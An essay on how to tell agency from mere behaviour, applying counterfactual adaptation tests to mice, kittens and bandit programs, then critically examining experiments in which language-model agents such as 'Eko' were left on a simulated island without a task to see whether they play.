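You can't tell from a record of what a system did, however long, whether the system aims at a result or just happens to produce it. A rock exactly the right size to block a pipe reduces the flow of water as well as anything could. Kenton and colleagues use this example to argue for asking what the system would do if the world worked differently. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. The rock is not an agent by this definition, because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

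They illustrate this with the mouse in the three squares. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right therefore brings cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

and going left with probability 0.3. Now make the ice so slippery that the mouse slips the wrong way three times out of four. Going left now brings cheese with probability 0.7. A mouse that goes right in order to get the cheese should switch to going left once it has had enough trials to learn about the ice, whereas a mouse that goes right by habit should carry on.

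A second check is whether the system stops adapting when its actions make no difference. Suppose the experimenter decides where the mouse ends up, whatever the mouse does. If the mouse still turned left or right according to where the cheese usually was, it would be reacting to the cheese rather than acting to get it.

The coin-flipper fails this test. If someone swaps the levers' payoffs, it still pulls each one half the time. The bear's pacing fails if the bear keeps to its eight steps whatever the result. The test applies to particular actions, so the same bear may pass when it turns over a log to get at the food underneath. The test also helps explain why a cat's routine hunting counts as agency and a bird's drunken stagger doesn't, which novelty couldn't explain. The cat changes its route if the bird in the hedge moves, and would change its methods if they stopped working, but nobody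 expects the drunken bird to adjust its stagger to achieve anything.

The leftward mouse gets a mixed verdict, which seems right. Its program passes if it adapts when the cheese becomes more common on one side. But while the cheese is equally likely to be at either end, changing the ice makes neither direction better, and the mouse keeps moving left. The program therefore acts to get cheese, but that goal doesn't explain why it goes left rather than right. Kenton and colleagues assume that agents settle ties in a fixed order, so that nobody mistakes an arbitrary change of habit for a response. Orseau and colleagues assumed that agents split evenly between tied options, and ended up treating the same mouse as a device.

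An ordinary thermostat does not count as an agent on its own, because it would keep switching the heater on in the cold even if an engineer rewired the heater to cool the room. Kenton and colleagues add that the thermostat's designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent. They draw the same distinction for programs that learn by trial and error, because the training process adapts but the finished program usually doesn't.

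This allowance creates a problem for play. If a kitten pounces by a fixed reflex, the kitten alone fails, but the kitten together with natural selection may pass, since selection would have favoured a different reflex in a different world. In a post from the series *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues treat this as a matter of degree. They use Dennett's distinction between creatures that adapt by evolution, by experience, by planning and by learning from others. A species may take many generations to grow warmer fur, while a person who feels cold puts on a coat. One can measure how quickly and how well a system adapts. For a claim about the kitten itself, only changes within its lifetime should count.

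### A toy that works differently

An experimenter could apply the test to play by putting a well-fed kitten in front of two pads and a window with a ball behind it. Pressing the left pad makes the ball jump, pressing the right one does nothing, and neither ever brings food. Once the kitten regularly presses the left pad, the experimenter swaps the pads. Later the experimenter disconnects both and lets the ball jump by itself, about as often as before.

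| What explains the pressing | After the swap | After the disconnection |
|---|---|---|
| The kitten presses to make the ball jump | Moves to the right pad | Gradually loses its preference |
| The kitten has a fixed habit of pressing the left pad | Stays with the left pad | Stays with the left pad |
| The sight of the ball excites the kitten, which then hits either pad | No lasting preference | Keeps hitting either pad |
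| The kitten presses at random | No preference | No preference |

The swap is more informative than breaking the toy. A kitten that stops playing with a broken toy may just be tired, but tiredness wouldn't make it change pads. The last two explanations would already look doubtful if the kitten had a strong preference for the left pad before the swap.

The insect studies come close to this design but don't fully match it. When one carousel stopped and another started, flies moved to the spinning one, but a fly with the fixed rule "walk towards whatever is spinning" would do the same without adapting its policy. Bees preferred balls that rolled to balls that didn't, which suggests that the rolling mattered to them, but nobody changed what a bee had to do to make a ball roll. An experiment could do so with, for example, balls that move only when a bee pushes them from one side.

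A negative result would be hard to interpret. The kitten might not notice that the pads had changed, might be too young to learn the new arrangement, or might not care about the change. For example, if the experimenter changed only the direction in which the ball jumped, a kitten that enjoyed any jump would have no reason to act differently. To design a fair test, the experimenter therefore needs some theory of what the kitten wants, though the test can reveal that the theory is wrong.

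A positive result can also misidentify the goal. Kenton and colleagues point out that the goal their method identifies depends on which things the observer includes. If the kitten presses the pad to learn how the ball behaves, but the observer records only the jumps, the method will identify the jumps as the goal.

A more serious difficulty is that a very simple program could pass. It would keep a running average of how often each pad has made the ball jump, usually press the pad with the higher average, and occasionally try the other. After the swap, the averages would change and the program would move to the pad that now works. This is a basic bandit algorithm with jumps as the reward instead of money, and it would count as an agent for the same reason as the kitten.

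If the program never adapts because its rule for using the averages stays the same, then neither does a kitten that learns by some fixed process in its brain. MacDermott and colleagues raise a related objection to Kenton and colleagues' method, which requires the observer to mark some variables as *mechanisms*, which fix how other variables behave. The definition doesn't determine which variables these are. According to the method, a model of the mouse with marked mechanisms contains an agent, but essentially the same model without them doesn't. Kagan and colleagues faced a similar problem with the bandit program, because they had to decide what belonged to its memory and what to its rule.

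### Whether gain still matters

The adaptation test excludes the coin, the pacing and the stagger without asking whether they bring any gain. Four systems show what happens when one adds that question back:

| System | Adapts when its actions have different effects | Adapts without food, safety or payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Coin-flipper | No | No |
| Cat hunting a bird | Yes | No, it hunts for food |
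| Bandit program that works for money | Yes | No, it works for a payoff |
| Kitten pressing a pad to make a ball jump | Yes | Yes |

Requiring both answers to be yes leaves only the kitten, which seems to be the result a defender of play would want. But the requirement excludes the hunting cat, which changes its methods when they fail and is as clear an example of an agent as the kitten. It also excludes the bandit program only because of what its programmer chose to reward. If the programmer rewards jumps of the ball instead of money, the program passes too, although it works exactly as before.

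One could avoid the first result by requiring only that an animal *can* adapt without a gain, not that it always does. A hunting cat would then count as an agent because it also plays. But an animal that hunted ingeniously and never played would still fail, and the program that works for jumps would still pass. The condition therefore adds little to the adaptation test as a way of deciding what is an agent.

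Excluding immediate gain is more useful in the design of the experiment. If the pads delivered fish, the kitten's move to the right pad would show that it acts to get fish, and we would learn nothing about the ball. With food, warmth and safety the same on both sides, the same move shows that the kitten is acting for something else. The change of pad shows that the animal is acting for something, and keeping gain out of the experiment helps to identify what that is.

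A defender of the criterion could build on this by saying that agency is the ability to act for many different ends, including ones the animal doesn't need. This proposal is reasonable, and one could test it by changing what the pads do. A kitten might learn to press for a jump, a rattle or a moving light, while the program works only for whatever it counts. But a programmer could make the program count rattles and lights too, and the defender would then have to say how many different ends are enough, or explain why it matters where the ends came from.

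## Machines left without a task

A language model is a program trained on an enormous amount of text, first to predict what comes next and then to follow instructions. Because that text describes most of what people do for fun, a programmer does not have to list ends for the model to pursue, as they would to give the pad-pressing program more ends. Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026), in *Is this machine playing?*, put a language model in charge of a body on a simulated island and gave it no task.

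Their paper opens with Huizinga's sentence that animals play and so must be more than merely mechanical. Their program is a real version of the mechanical toy cat imagined earlier, and it raises the same questions of whether it plays and whether playing would make it an agent.

### Thirty hours on an island

The program, called Eko, is an ordinary coding assistant (Claude Code running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7) given a body, a folder of text files for memory, and a small program that starts each session and keeps it going.

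The island has raised platforms, twelve cubes, a rock, a ring and a column called the Spire, which is its highest point. Eko reads a text list of where everything is, without pictures, and acts through six commands: move, jump, stop, pick up, place and throw. There is no score. Every hour the controlling program clears the session and resets the island, leaving only the text files. One file records events, and another records techniques and beliefs.

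Thirteen copies each ran for thirty hours from the same starting point. Eight stacked cubes or used the rock as a step to reach the Spire, which is too high to jump onto from the nearest platform. Four built towers of at least ten cubes. Run 9 spelled its name in cubes, accidentally threw the ring into the ocean and built a heart on the ground as a memorial to the ring. After the island reset, it used the ring as a basketball hoop and set up cubes as bowling pins. Run 12 drew a different figure on the ground in each of 25 consecutive sessions, including an anchor, a butterfly and a sailboat. Some runs also spent long stretches doing nothing and, when prompted to go on, replied each time with a single full stop.

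The runs differed a good deal even though they had the same model, instructions and island. The differences must have started with chance events, such as the randomness in how a language model picks words, and then been preserved in the notes. Early in run 12, the model wrote that jumping was useless for climbing, marked this as verified and added a note not to waste time on it. It never got onto a raised platform. Its devotion to drawing may stem largely from that mistake, though it looks like a personal taste.

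### Four signs of play

Cloos and colleagues argue that the runs show four signs of play, which they take from several theories.

In run 1, the machine placed eight cubes round a structure it called the Cathedral. It then set out to hop round the whole circle, following its own rule that it must not touch the ground.

Run 12's drawings are one example of *recurrence with variation*. In another run, the machine began by throwing and catching a single cube and went on to juggle several objects.

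In an example of make-believe from run 10, the machine laid out twelve cubes as a clock face and, at four in the afternoon, stood at the four o'clock position as the hour hand.

*Goals held lightly and pursued for their own sake.* In run 10, the program also announced a record of fifty rounds of juggling, then found that they had taken only 2.4 seconds, less than the 2.6 seconds or so that a single throw takes to go up and come down. It had been grabbing the cubes again just after letting go. It cancelled the record and managed ten real rounds in 30.7 seconds. This is an odd example of a goal held lightly, because the program held itself to the goal more strictly than anyone had asked. Since nobody was going to check the result, it better illustrates a goal pursued for its own sake.

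Another language model, Claude Opus 5, measured the signs by reading the records. It compared three runs at a time, one each from Opus 4.7 and Anthropic's smaller models Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, with the models' names removed. It picked out episodes and rated each from 0 to 100 on every sign, using examples of human play as a guide. Only movements and handling of objects counted as evidence of an episode, though the program's words could help interpret them. Over the first ten hours, the Opus runs scored about five times as high as the Haiku runs on each sign.

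These scores are sums over episodes, so a run can score higher just by doing more. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), a comparison of 20 models, found that more capable models tend to do more when left free. The fivefold difference may therefore be partly due to a difference in activity.

The rating scale for the fourth sign has a more serious fault. Its example of a score of 50 is someone who decides to build a tower, sees it wobble, widens the base and finishes it, which is ordinary competent building. The score rises to 100 if the builder abandons the tower halfway and makes a bridge. Neither example shows that the builder acts for the sake of the activity. Cloos and colleagues infer this motive mainly from having assigned no task.

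They also had a model judge compile a catalogue of play episodes under somewhat different rules. It lists 682 episodes in 23 runs, an average of about 38 per Opus run, 15 per run with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 22 per run with Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6. Under these rules, any new goal the program set itself could count under the first sign. The first entry is run 1's attempt to climb the Spire by whatever means worked. But the philosopher Bernard Suits, whom the paper cites on this point, defined games by the unnecessary obstacles that players accept, and a climber who uses whatever means work has accepted none.

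Model judges can also disagree. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, had six models rate the same 18 records for signs of experience on a ten-point scale. The correlation between judges was 0.23, and ratings for some records ranged from 1 to 9. Judges may agree more about play, which is easier to recognise than experience, but Cloos and colleagues report no comparison with human observers.

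Anthropic has released more models since Opus 4.7, including the judge, but the paper reports no island runs with them. Its results can't be assumed to hold for successors of the models tested.

### What the programs learned

The researchers then gave each of the thirteen experienced programs four tasks, with an hour per task, and compared them with thirteen new programs whose memory files were empty.

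| Task | After thirty hours on the island | Newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| Build as many five-cube towers as possible | 8 of 13 built more than two; the most was 16 | 2 of 13 built more than two; the most was 6 |
| Put objects on the Spire | 10.3 on average | 3.5 on average |
| Throw a cube onto the Spire without climbing | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest tower | About the same | About the same |

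Twelve cubes make only two five-cube towers, so anyone who builds more must have discovered that throwing the rock hard enough produces extra cubes. If experience made no difference, a gap at least as wide as 8 against 2, in either direction, would occur by chance about 4% of the time.

Since the model did not change, the improvement had to come from the files, and the researchers tested this by editing them. When they deleted every mention of the rock technique from run 2's files, its average fell from six towers to two, while its scores on the other tasks stayed the same. Run 7's notes contained the false claim that cubes had to be thrown into place to build a tower. Deleting that claim made its towers taller. Each edit involved one chosen set of notes, tested five times before and after, so the results show that these notes affected performance but not how often notes do so.

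The programs clearly learned, in the sense that something they recorded in one session changed what they could do in another. It is much less clear that they learned by playing, because the comparison is between thirty hours of experience and none. Showing that play made the difference would require a third group that spent thirty hours on the same island with an assigned task, such as finding and writing down every useful technique, and that group might well have learned more.

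Cloos and colleagues also report no run in which the body moved at random. A random mover would probably build few towers, but it would sometimes throw the rock hard. A language model that only watched and took notes could have recorded the extra cubes. If newcomers did as well with those notes as with Eko's, exposure to the island alone would explain the benefit. Scoring the same run would also show how easily the play judge labels random movement as play.

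One newcomer's record also shows that the absence of a task may matter little. Asked to build towers, it built two, said this was the maximum and went to look for interesting things it hadn't tried. It put down the rock, noticed a new cube beside it, threw the rock again to test the effect and ended with five towers. This exploration resembled that in the free runs, but it happened during an assigned task and brought a gain within the hour.

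### Did the instructions produce the play?

The standard runs included a file describing Eko as naturally curious, easily bored and fond of exploring and learning. The project page, *Is this Machine Playing?*, describes Eko as having a curious disposition and no goal. A person told to be curious who then built towers might only be doing as asked, and the same could be true of Eko.

To test this, the researchers ran five more copies without the file and with the other instructions cut to a few lines. They saw no clear difference in the range of activities. This is useful evidence that the file wasn't needed, although a moderate effect could easily go undetected in five runs. The evidence covers only range, because the comparison of play scores and the catalogue both exclude these runs.

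Two other influences remained. The memory file came with advice to record techniques, label hypotheses and note what would confirm or refute them. The paper says that nobody prompted Eko to experiment, but Eko read this advice every hour, which gave it some encouragement to do so. Whenever Eko stopped, it also received an automatic request to keep doing whatever it wanted.

The automatic message may matter more than the curiosity file. The researchers needed the message because the model frequently ended its turn and waited. They added the hourly resets because, after a few hours without them, the program grew less active and often fell into idle loops. Their conclusion that Eko "did not simply wait" therefore applies only to a program that was never allowed to wait for long.

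In a test, Anthropic connected two copies of Claude Opus 4 and told them that they had complete freedom. According to Nautilus' *This Is What Happens When AI Talks to Itself*, the copies nearly always discussed consciousness, and by thirty turns most conversations had moved on to themes such as cosmic unity. When the copies could end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns, so the later, stranger behaviour depended on their being unable to stop.

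Models without a task often do very little. In *Read and Ignore* (2026), ten models received material from public services and were free to decide what to do with it. They read the records in 96.9% of the open-ended runs but produced something or chose a task in only 18.7%, and most runs were idle. In about a third of the runs set in these scenarios, the model wrote that it needed an instruction, compared with 1.2% of runs in a sandbox without this context. Models may be more likely to expect orders in an office full of records than on an island with cubes and a ring to play with. But most of these models were not the ones tested on the island, so the setting may not fully explain the difference.

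A machine that acts without a task has not necessarily chosen a goal of its own. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) replaced the task description with a meaningless row of x's and found that models could carry on acting. Some remarked that the task was missing and then acted anyway. A model trained to produce a next action may produce one even when it has nothing to achieve.

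But instruction can't be the whole explanation. GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 had the same curiosity file and automatic message as the models in the standard runs, but took up a much narrower range of activities. Only one GPT-5.5 run has a record of building a tower, and no Kimi run has a record of laying out a pattern on the ground. These models ran inside different coding assistants, each with its own standard instructions, which may account for part of the difference. The rest presumably comes from how the companies trained the models.

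Better experiments would vary the instructions further. *TerraLingua* (2026) compares groups of programs that receive no motivation, mild encouragement or an explicit request to be creative. The mild version tells programs they have no set goal, then suggests exploring, surviving, cooperating, competing and fighting. The most informative addition to the island experiment would be a file describing Eko as placid and easily contented. The curiosity file would look unimportant if the towers and games continued, but if they stopped, Eko would seem largely to act out whatever character it is given.

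### Imitation

Basketball, bowling, clocks and memorials appear often in the human writing that language models are trained on. The model may have taken up these activities because people in stories do such things on an empty island.

Studies with other models support this explanation. Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025), in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, told a small model, Qwen3-4B, to be curious and propose its own tasks. Over repeated runs it wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a palindrome checker and several programs to recognise perfect squares. These are standard beginners' exercises, which Nachkov and colleagues attribute to the model's training data. The model also set itself the same task again when it had not recorded that the task was done. Storing the task, the action and the outcome together gave the most varied results. Run 12 on the island similarly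 began its sessions by checking a list of its earlier drawings and choosing a shape that was missing. A short program that crossed shapes off a list would produce the same variety.

Szeider told six models that they had no task and could do what they wanted, and ran each three times for ten cycles. GPT-5 and o3 took on a project in every run. In one run, for instance, o3 designed a search algorithm inspired by ants, wrote code for it and looked for bugs, although it could not run the code. Claude Opus 4.1 turned to philosophy in every run, mostly about its own nature. In other runs, models experimented on themselves. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, incorrectly predicted its own next action and wrote that this was fascinating. Szeider thinks training on human text best explains these patterns.

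Models also differ in the ways one would expect if training sets their preferences. These differences needn't reflect how much agency each model has, because a program that always starts a project is no more obviously an agent than one that always starts philosophising. What models choose also depends on the kind of freedom they have. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, a model judge labelled 84% of 400 free-choice essays "contemplative", but different models chose different tasks once they had tools. When AI Digest let a group of models do as they liked for a week, one Claude model played the number puzzle 2048 and another worked through Sudoku, according to a model-written summary.

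Cloos and colleagues reply that replaying memorised examples can't be the whole explanation, because the island was new and the programs acquired knowledge that helped them later. They are right about exact replay, since the program in run 2 could not have learned from any text how hard to throw that rock. But imitation can be looser than replay. Someone who has only read about bowling can set up ten cubes and roll a rock at them, even if they have never seen the cubes or the rock before.

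Their best evidence against simple imitation comes from run 1, in which the machine threw a cube straight up while jumping. The cube reached a height of about 32, compared with the predicted height of about 26. The machine proposed that the cube had inherited some of the body's upward speed. If so, a cube thrown while falling should peak below the 19.55 measured for a standing throw, even though it would start from higher up. The machine tested this, and the cube reached only 16.27.

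*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) argues that current programs of this kind explore at random and that researchers shouldn't call them curious. But the program chose the falling throw because it would separate two explanations, so "random" describes it poorly. The test still relies on standard physics, and a model could have learned both the law and the habit of testing it from books, but it had to find out for itself that the law held on this island.

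This discovery occurred in six of the thirteen runs. The researchers hadn't known that their simulator worked this way, because the language model they had used to write its code had added the rule without being asked. The discovery was therefore new to them, but hardly outside what language models had already learned.

Imitation doesn't rule out agency, and nobody concludes that children playing basketball aren't agents because they learned it from other people. But imitation does weaken the evidence, much as the practice hypothesis did for the kitten. If a model trained on descriptions of play would behave playfully whether or not it was an agent, its playful behaviour is weak evidence of agency. The program's own comments have the same weakness. In run 1 it wrote that it wanted to walk through a stone forest once more before it disappeared, which a kitten couldn't do, but unlike a kitten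 it had been trained on millions of sentences by people who wanted such things.

### Applying the criteria

The four signs overlap only partly with Burghardt's five criteria for recognising play, and Cloos and colleagues don't go through the five one by one. Burghardt's criteria give the following results for the island.

| Criterion | Result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete function | Positive, but uninformative | Nothing on the island could feed, protect or reward the program |
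| Spontaneity or reward | Mixed | The programs chose their activities, but a message kept them going, and nobody tested what they found rewarding |
| Modified form | Missing | Nobody compared free activities with a serious version |
| Flexible repetition | Positive | Run 12's drawings, run 1's juggling |
| Relaxation | Missing | The program has no hunger or illness, and nobody has said what stress would be for it |

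The first result shows how much the gainless criterion depends on the setting. Eko received no food, points or intrinsic reward during its thirty hours. If those are the only gains that count, all of its behaviour is left unexplained, including the full stops it typed while resting. The bumblebees' ball-rolling was informative because they ignored available sugar to do it. An island with a second activity that earned points would be a better test, because the program could then give up points to do something else.

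The researchers watched programs build towers both when asked and unasked, but did not compare the form of the two. They could easily check whether the unasked versions were more exaggerated, less complete or more varied.

Cloos and colleagues present their account as purely behavioural. They don't identify the mechanism behind the activities, and they leave open whether the program experiences fun or anything else. UNN's *AI agents were left alone without any tasks* reports that Eunice Yiu, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told MIT Technology Review that the models might be playing but that the paper doesn't show it. She wanted more evidence about the cognition involved.

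The adaptation test is whether a system would act differently if its actions had different effects. In several runs, the system changed its method when a project it had chosen failed. In run 10, it first waited 1.4 seconds between rounds of juggling and dropped a cube. It then worked out that the throw took longer and waited 2.4 seconds. Run 12 is a negative case, because the system's note about jumping stopped it from making the attempts that would have corrected the note. It stayed on the ground even when the researchers later gave it tasks that climbing would have helped with.

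In a Kimi run, the effect of an action seems to have changed by accident, though nobody deliberately made such a change. According to the catalogue, jumping became much weaker than in earlier hours. The program had been carrying the ring to a high platform called the Peak. It then identified which platforms it could still reach and took the ring to a lower one. This looks like adaptation towards a goal nobody had set. But the description comes from a model judge, and the paper doesn't explain why the jumps got weaker.

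A planned version could use the rule found in run 1. In the simulator's code, a thrown object receives 0.35 times the body's velocity. The researchers could wait until a program was regularly throwing cubes during jumps to set height records, then secretly change the number to −0.35. Throws on the way up would then fall short, and throws on the way down would go higher. A program aiming for height should switch to throwing as it falls, while one following its notes by habit should carry on as before.

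If the program switched, it would be pursuing height without being rewarded for it or told to seek it. That would be stronger evidence than the catalogue's 682 episodes, because a program can't learn from a description of bowling in its training data that the physics has just changed. But a bandit algorithm that uses height as its reward would switch too, so the result wouldn't distinguish Eko from one. The remaining difference is that a programmer has to choose height for the bandit algorithm, whereas Eko settled on it from among many things it might have done. Whether that makes Eko an agent depends on whether a preference acquired from human text can be its own.
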